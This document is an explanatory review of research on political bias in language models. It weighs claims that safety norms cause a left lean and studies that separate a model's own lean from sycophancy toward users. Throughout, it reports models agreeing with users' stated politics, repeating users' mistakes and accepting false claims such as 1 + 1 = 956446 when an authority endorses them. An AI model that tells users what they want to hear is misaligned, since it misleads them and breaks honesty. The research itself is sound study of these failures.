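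### Do the training norms themselves lean left?

In *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, the philosopher Thilo Hagendorff explains the bias in a way that doesn't depend on biased raters or documents. Developers train models to be helpful, harmless and honest. Being harmless in practice means avoiding hate speech, discrimination and exclusion. Developers' guidelines therefore cover harm and fairness, which moral foundations theory links with liberals, but leave out loyalty, authority and sanctity. Being honest requires following the scientific consensus, which people on the far right reject more often on climate change and vaccines. Hagendorff concludes that a model trained to be harmless and honest "must necessarily exhibit left-wing political bias", and that critics of this bias are in effect arguing against the norms of harmlessness and honesty.

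The weakest step in the argument is inferring answers on particular policies from a correlation between values and political sides. Suppose half of all people put avoiding harm first, half support a certain policy, and the correlation between the two is 0.3. Then only 65% of those who put harm first support the policy. This correlation is also among people, who may hold the value and support the policy for separate reasons. Deriving a policy from the rule "avoid harm" also requires knowing whose harm counts and what the policy would do. People can fully accept the rule and still oppose abortion because they believe it harms a child, or oppose gun control because they believe guns protect their owners.

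Hagendorff also cites research linking left-led governments to lower inequality and better public health. This evidence has the same gap, since an average over governments doesn't show whether a particular policy, such as rent control, does more good than harm.

If the norms cause the left lean, it should be strongest on subjects they directly address. A rule against demeaning people for their sexuality excludes some arguments against gay marriage, and a rule to report scientific findings settles whether people are warming the climate, though not whether to tax carbon or build nuclear plants. The evidence from reward models is mixed. The public ones leaned strongly left on climate change, but also on infrastructure, which the norms barely address. Those trained only on factual truth barely leaned left on climate change.

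Hagendorff also attributes the leanings more to post-training than to the base model. But Ceron and colleagues found that the base version of OLMo 3, which had no harmlessness training, had the same leanings as the finished assistant. Post-training can also produce leanings that these norms don't explain, such as Qwen's preference for China.

The strongest evidence against Hagendorff's "necessarily" is an experiment in which Gaebler and colleagues moved models across a wide political range while keeping the weights on other desired behaviours fixed. Hagendorff could answer that the conservative versions may have been less harmless in practice, because a large political reward can outweigh the others even if their weights stay the same. That answer would not apply to a model that presents both sides. He holds that genuine neutrality implies moral relativism or indifference to harm, but this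 follows only if the model must be neutral about everything. A model can correct a false claim about vaccines, refuse to write racist abuse, and still give the arguments for and against the death penalty.

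## Is the shift really agreement with the user?

Training could make a model's political answers firmer by making it favour one side more strongly or agree more readily with whoever is asking. A test that puts each question once, with no information about the user, can't distinguish between these effects.

Researchers can separate a model's political lean from its sycophancy by asking it the same question with paired biographies of users who have opposite politics. If a model supports a carbon tax 90% of the time for a liberal user and 40% of the time for a conservative one, its lean is the midpoint, 65%, and its sycophancy is the 50-point gap. A model that supports the tax 75% and 25% of the time is just as sycophantic but has no lean, because its midpoint is 50%.

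This separation depends partly on the scale. Averaging the log-odds instead of the percentages gives a midpoint of 71%, because moving from 80% to 90% is a larger change in log-odds than moving from 50% to 60%. For the same reason, a model that already leans far left has little room to move further left for a liberal user, so it may look less sycophantic towards liberals than it is.

If nothing in the prompt identifies the user, sycophancy can produce a lean only if the model assumes a particular audience. A simple way to describe this is to treat the answer without a cue as a weighted average of the two answers above:

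support without a cue = w × 90% + (1 − w) × 40%

where w is the weight the model gives to a liberal user.

| Weight on a liberal user (w) | Support without a cue |
|---|---|
| 0% | 40% |
| 50% | 65% |
| 80% | 80% |
| 100% | 90% |

Training could raise w without changing how the model answers either user. If w rose from 50% to 80%, the model's answers to a standard questionnaire would move 15 points to the left, but a test that describes the user would show no change in lean or sycophancy.

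### Does the model assume a liberal audience?

Törnberg and Schimmel tested this assumption on six leading models, using the 500 survey questions that most divide Democrats from Republicans. They asked each question with no introduction, then after the words "As a progressive Democrat, I want your view on the following question", then with "conservative Republican" in place of "progressive Democrat". The table shows the range across the six models.

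| What the prompt says about the user | Answers closer to Democrats than to Republicans |
|---|---|
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Nothing | 70–77% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

The gap between the two kinds of user is at least 42 points for every model. The highest possible midpoint is 68%, the average of 93% and 43%, so all six models were to the left of their own midpoint when they were given no information about the user. This is what we would expect if they answered as though their audience were mostly progressive.

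Törnberg and Schimmel emphasise that, by their distance measure, the models moved about eight times as far for the conservative as for the progressive. Much of this difference probably arises because a model that already gives the Democrats' most popular answer can't get much closer to them. In log-odds, using the midpoint of each range in the table, the move to the right is a little under twice the move to the left.

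They also found that models with a stronger left lean moved further right for the conservative, with a correlation of 0.80, and interpreted this as a sign that the models adapt to their audience. But if the conservative cue brings all the models to roughly the same position, those that start further left will move further right, whatever caused their initial lean.

In a more direct test, the models had to name the answer that the person asking wanted to hear before giving their own. On the 30 most partisan questions, they named the Democrats' answer 87% of the time for the progressive user, 19% for the conservative user and 75% when the prompt did not describe the user. The last figure is about 82% of the way from the conservative figure to the progressive one.

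Another possible explanation for this result is that a model assumes researchers want the correct answer and so names the answer it would give anyway. The 75% would then be a result of the model's own lean rather than an explanation for it. When the same models had to place the undescribed user on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), their average rating was 3.9, almost exactly in the middle.

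The results for politically neutral users also suggest that the assumed audience doesn't fully explain the lean. On the same 30 questions, the conservative cue moved answers away from the Democrats' by 0.47 on the distance scale. The cue for an "ordinary American answering a survey" moved them by only 0.035 and the cue for a retiree by 0.032, while the cue for a student doing homework made almost no difference. If the lean came mainly from assuming that the user is a liberal academic, the retiree cue should have moved the answers much further. Törnberg and Schimmel themselves don't claim that the lean would disappear with a neutral prompt.

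The wording of the cue is another complication, because "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" can sound like a request to answer as a conservative Republican. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) mentions research that separates users' statements about themselves ("I am") from role-play instructions ("You are"). Törnberg and Schimmel accept that instruction-following almost certainly contributes to the shift, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The models also moved right, though less far, when the user claimed to be a researcher at the conservative Heritage Foundation studying policy attitudes, and that claim doesn't sound like a request for conservative answers.

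Researchers can also look for an assumed audience in a model's internal activity. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) used science questions that a model answered correctly until the user suggested a wrong answer. They copied the model's internal activity from the run without the suggestion into the run with it, one layer at a time, to see when this restored the correct answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, the copying began to have an effect around layer 12, but the model's answer became readable only from layer 17, so the user's opinion influenced the model before it had settled on an answer.

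A small number of attention heads, the components that move information between words, carried the user's opinion. Switching them off removed most of the agreement and barely reduced accuracy when the user gave no opinion. In prompts without an opinion, these heads did not strongly encode the correct or the wrong answer, so there is no sign that they carried an assumed user's view. But a model has little reason to assume a user's view on science questions. Repeating the measurement on questions about abortion or taxes would reveal more about the assumed audience than asking the model what the user wants to hear.

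### The dispute over base models

If agreement with the user explains why preference training changed a model's political answers, that training should also have changed how much the model agrees. Later papers describe the 2022 result differently. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Simple Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, write both that RLHF increased sycophancy in Anthropic's models and that it "does not reduce (and sometimes increases)" sycophancy. They also report that larger models were more sycophantic. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites the 2022 work as evidence that sycophancy is already present in base models.

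Some readers were surprised to see strong sycophancy in a base model, because a short biography followed by a question gives little indication that the next speaker will agree with the person described. One sceptic ran part of the 2022 test on OpenAI's models soon after the paper appeared, then repeated the analysis in 2023 with public code. The sceptic understood the paper to have found that agreement rose steeply with model size but was about the same after any amount of RLHF, including none.

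OpenAI's base models, by contrast, agreed with the user on questions about language research only slightly more often than guessing would (about 50%). The rate was 53.7% for davinci and 53.5% for the newer davinci-002. Sycophancy also varied widely among OpenAI's tuned models, and text-davinci-002 showed far more of it than text-davinci-001.

Perez asked whether different scoring rules explained the discrepancy between the two analyses, but switching rules made almost no difference. Someone else noticed that the reanalysis had left out the opening words "I believe the best answer is". Adding them raised davinci's agreement to 56.7% and lowered davinci-002's to 52.6%, both still far from the strong agreement reported in 2022.

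Another suggestion was that Anthropic's model with zero steps of RLHF might not have been a true base model. In earlier work, Anthropic had first trained its models to behave as if they had just read fourteen conversations with a polite, helpful assistant, a technique called context distillation. A model trained this way might well have learned to agree with users before RLHF began. But Perez had already said that the 2022 work did not use context distillation. The difference may come from the two companies' training texts, since people mostly agree with one another on some websites and mostly argue on others.

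Wei and colleagues tested a third company's models, Google's PaLM, on the 2022 questions about language research, philosophy and politics, with 1,000 examples of each. Agreement with the user rose by 19.8% from the base model with 8 billion parameters to the one with 62 billion, and by another 10.0% from there to the one with 540 billion. When the researchers removed the users' opinions from the prompts, the models no longer favoured the answers that had matched those opinions, so the rise was a response to the user. The researchers suggest that larger models may be better at working out which option fits the person described. Sycophancy can therefore appear in a base model, although OpenAI's models show that it doesn't always.

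Instruction tuning, a form of supervised fine-tuning, further increased agreement with the user in PaLM models of every size, by an average of 26.0% in the smallest. This training used example tasks and no human comparisons of answers, so an assistant can be more sycophantic than its base model without any preference training. Wei and colleagues suspect that the examples did not teach the models to distinguish a user's opinion from an instruction. They also mention that ChatGPT and Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, were not significantly sycophantic in preliminary tests.

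The tuned models even tended to accept the claim that 1 + 1 = 956446 when a supposed professor of mathematics endorsed it. Without an accompanying opinion, all but the smallest model rejected the claim nearly every time.

To reduce this behaviour, Wei and colleagues trained the models on claims whose truth did not depend on the user's opinion. They built the claims from 17 public data sets, for example by stating that "this movie is great" expresses a positive sentiment. A randomly generated user then agreed or disagreed with each claim, but the correct answer was the same either way. The researchers left out claims that the model got wrong even when no user opinion was given, since these could only teach it to guess.

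After 1,000 training steps, the models repeated users' views between 4.7% and 10.0% less often on the 2022 questions, although the new data contained no opinion questions. The larger models also stopped accepting false sums, but the smallest model started accepting them all. The remedy therefore seems to work only on models that can recognise which claims are true.

If sycophancy hardly changed during the same training, as the early results suggest, it can't alone explain the stronger political views claimed in 2022. But Wei and colleagues' phrase "sometimes increases" leaves open the possibility that sycophancy rose in some cases. A test that describes the user would also miss a change in the audience the model assumes when no user is described, which is the weight w in the formula above.

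Newer open models also seem to develop much of this behaviour before preference training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tested OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3 after each stage of training, partly with the 2022 sycophancy questions, and concluded that sycophancy arises mainly in pretraining and SFT.

However, the answer may depend on the kind of sycophancy. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) describes research that distinguishes deferring to an opinion in the prompt from abandoning a correct answer when challenged. The base models rarely abandoned correct answers under a bare challenge, but post-trained models did. The political tests with biographies measure deference to the user's views, so they would not detect a rise in abandoning correct answers.

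### Do people reward agreement?

Even if sycophancy starts earlier, human judgements could strengthen it. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), including Perez, looked for an incentive to be sycophantic in 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public preference data. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's beliefs. They then used these comparisons in a regression to predict which answer people had chosen.

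The regression predicted 71.3% of choices correctly in new data, almost as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, though not always the best. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen. No single feature changed that probability by more than about six percentage points.

Even a six-point difference could matter, because strong optimisation can turn a slight preference among raters into a lopsided answer. The incentive to be truthful would limit this effect on factual questions. But a question such as whether the state should execute murderers may involve no factual error to penalise, so that incentive would not counteract the incentive to agree.

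In practice, optimisation had mixed effects. Sharma and colleagues had an early Claude model write up to 32 answers to each prompt and used Claude 2's reward model to select the best. When there were more answers to choose from, the selected answer was less likely to adopt a user's suggestion about a factual question or repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, the model became more likely to repeat users' mistakes and to praise a text more when the user liked it. Both behaviours were already present when reinforcement learning began, so the researchers suspected that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning also contribute.

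They also had the reward model compare answers to users who stated one of 266 misconceptions. It preferred a persuasive answer that agreed with the user to a brief correction 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually won, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer won 45% of the time. This was a demanding test because another reward model had rated each agreeing answer the best of 4,096 attempts. Crowd workers also chose false answers more often when the misconceptions were harder. But they were judging misconceptions attributed to someone else, so their mistakes show that they found the false answers convincing, not that people like having their own views confirmed.

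A later analysis, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), found a weaker incentive to agree with users in HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. Preferred answers validated the user somewhat more on average, but many pairs of answers were tied, and the size of the difference varied between collections. The largest differences were often in cases where agreement was appropriate. Preference data may therefore reward agreement with some users on some subjects, which is too uneven an incentive to predict how political answers will change overall.

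### When users don't state their politics

Few people state their party before asking a question, so *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) includes tests in which users reveal their politics through the opinions they express. *Framing the Narrative* varies contested terms and politically loaded premises as well as biographies, so a prompt can suggest which side the user is on without describing them.

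In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) studied how models respond to users when they have information about them from ordinary conversations. Thirty-eight American students spent two weeks using a chatbot based on GPT-4.1 Mini for anything from coursework to travel plans, sending an average of 90 messages each. Seventeen were liberal, ten moderate and eleven conservative.

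The researchers then had GPT-4.1 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 explain one possible government policy on each of ten subjects, including abortion, immigration and taxes. Each student saw explanations written with and without their conversation history, and rated from 1 to 4 how similar each was to their own views. The models also tried to describe each student's politics, and the student rated the description from −2 (very inaccurate) to +2 (very accurate). A model that declined to guess got 0.

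Access to the history did not by itself bring the explanations significantly closer to the students' views (+0.18 for Claude, −0.04 for GPT). But each additional point of accuracy in the model's description of a student's politics went with a rise in closeness of 0.20 for Claude and 0.12 for GPT. On a scale with a range of three points, the change was therefore 0.40 higher for Claude and 0.24 higher for GPT when the model described a student's politics very accurately than when it couldn't infer them.

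This fits the idea that models adapt their politics to users they understand, but some of the association could come from students who rated everything generously. The same students rated both the descriptions and the explanations, and the regression includes the accuracy ratings only for explanations written with the history.

The same information can affect other forms of agreement differently. Jain and colleagues also asked models for advice on personal conflicts in which the user was at fault. When the prompt included a profile of the user drawn from the conversations, Gemini 2.5 Pro became 45% more likely to suggest no wrongdoing by the user, but GPT-5.1 showed no significant change. How readily a model excuses a user's behavior is therefore a poor guide to whether it will adopt the user's politics.

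### Debates with left-wing and right-wing users

Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026) found in *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* that models accept left-wing and right-wing arguments at different rates. A model that simply agreed with whoever was talking to it should accept both equally often. The researchers tested one Llama model and three Qwen models in about 150,000 simulated five-turn conversations, in which a user tried to persuade the model to share their view on a proposition from the Political Compass Test.

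In many of these conversations, the researchers assigned the user's position separately from the user's ideology, so a left-wing user might oppose a tax rise because it burdens workers, while a right-wing user might oppose it as state overreach. Other language models then judged whether the model accepted the user's argument. The table shows how often it did so by the final turn.

| User | Defends the progressive position | Defends the conservative position |
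|---|---|---|
| Left | 80.1% | 37.0% |
| Radical right | 45.9% | 10.8% |
| All users | 68.4% | 26.7% |

The models accepted arguments for progressive positions far more often than arguments against them. They also accepted left-wing users' arguments more often, whichever side the users took. After adjustment for other differences, left-wing users succeeded 13.6 percentage points more often than ordinary right-wing users. Pure sycophancy would give the same percentage in every cell.

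The models were also sycophantic, because they accepted both progressive and conservative positions more often when users persisted. Between the first turn and the fifth, acceptance rose from 40.3% to 68.4% for progressive ones and from 7.3% to 26.7% for conservative ones. The gap between the two widened in percentage points but narrowed slightly in log-odds. User pressure changed the models' answers a great deal but did not remove their lean.

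Elbouanani and colleagues' design can't separate the effect of the user from the effect of the argument, although they describe the models as more receptive to left-leaning users. The left-wing and right-wing users gave different reasons, and the models may have preferred the left-wing reasons no matter who gave them. To isolate the effect of the user, the researchers would need to attribute the same argument to users with different politics.

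The same pattern appeared when the researchers reconstructed 5,376 real debates from Debate.org, a website where people argued in rounds and readers voted for a winner. By the fifth turn, the models accepted 39.0% of arguments from left-wing participants, 15.5% from right-wing participants and 3.3% from radical right-wing participants. Few debates lasted that long. Participants also chose their own subjects and sides, so these gaps partly reflect what people argued about. Across all turns, the adjusted difference between left and right was 7.6 points.

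In another version, the models saw both participants in the same conversation, so agreeing with the current speaker could no longer favour one side. They still preferred the left-wing participant in 61% of the relevant comparisons and the right-wing participant in 33%.

These results can be reconciled with Törnberg and Schimmel's finding that models adapted more to conservatives than to progressives. They measured how far the answers moved from a starting point on the left, and a model can move further for conservatives and still agree with them less. In their study, 85–93% of the final answers were closer to the user's party when the user was a progressive Democrat, compared with 57–86% when the user was a conservative Republican.

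Elbouanani and colleagues also tested whether fine-tuning on new text could change the pattern. They trained copies of two Qwen models on 52,304 political articles from Wikipedia, and other copies on articles about the same subjects from Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by xAI's Grok. The table shows how many percentage points more often each copy accepted arguments from left-wing users than from right-wing users.

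| Model | After Wikipedia | After Grokipedia | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +13.1 | −1.2 | 14.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.6 | +0.1 | 8.5 |

Training on Grokipedia removed almost all of the left-wing users' advantage in both models. In the smaller model the advantage fell to −1.2, which is too close to zero to be good evidence of a right-wing preference, although radical right-wing users did gain the most. The experiment used no human preference judgements, so text alone was enough to change which users' arguments the models accepted. This doesn't show that the original preference came from text like Wikipedia's, because further training can offset a preference whatever its origin.
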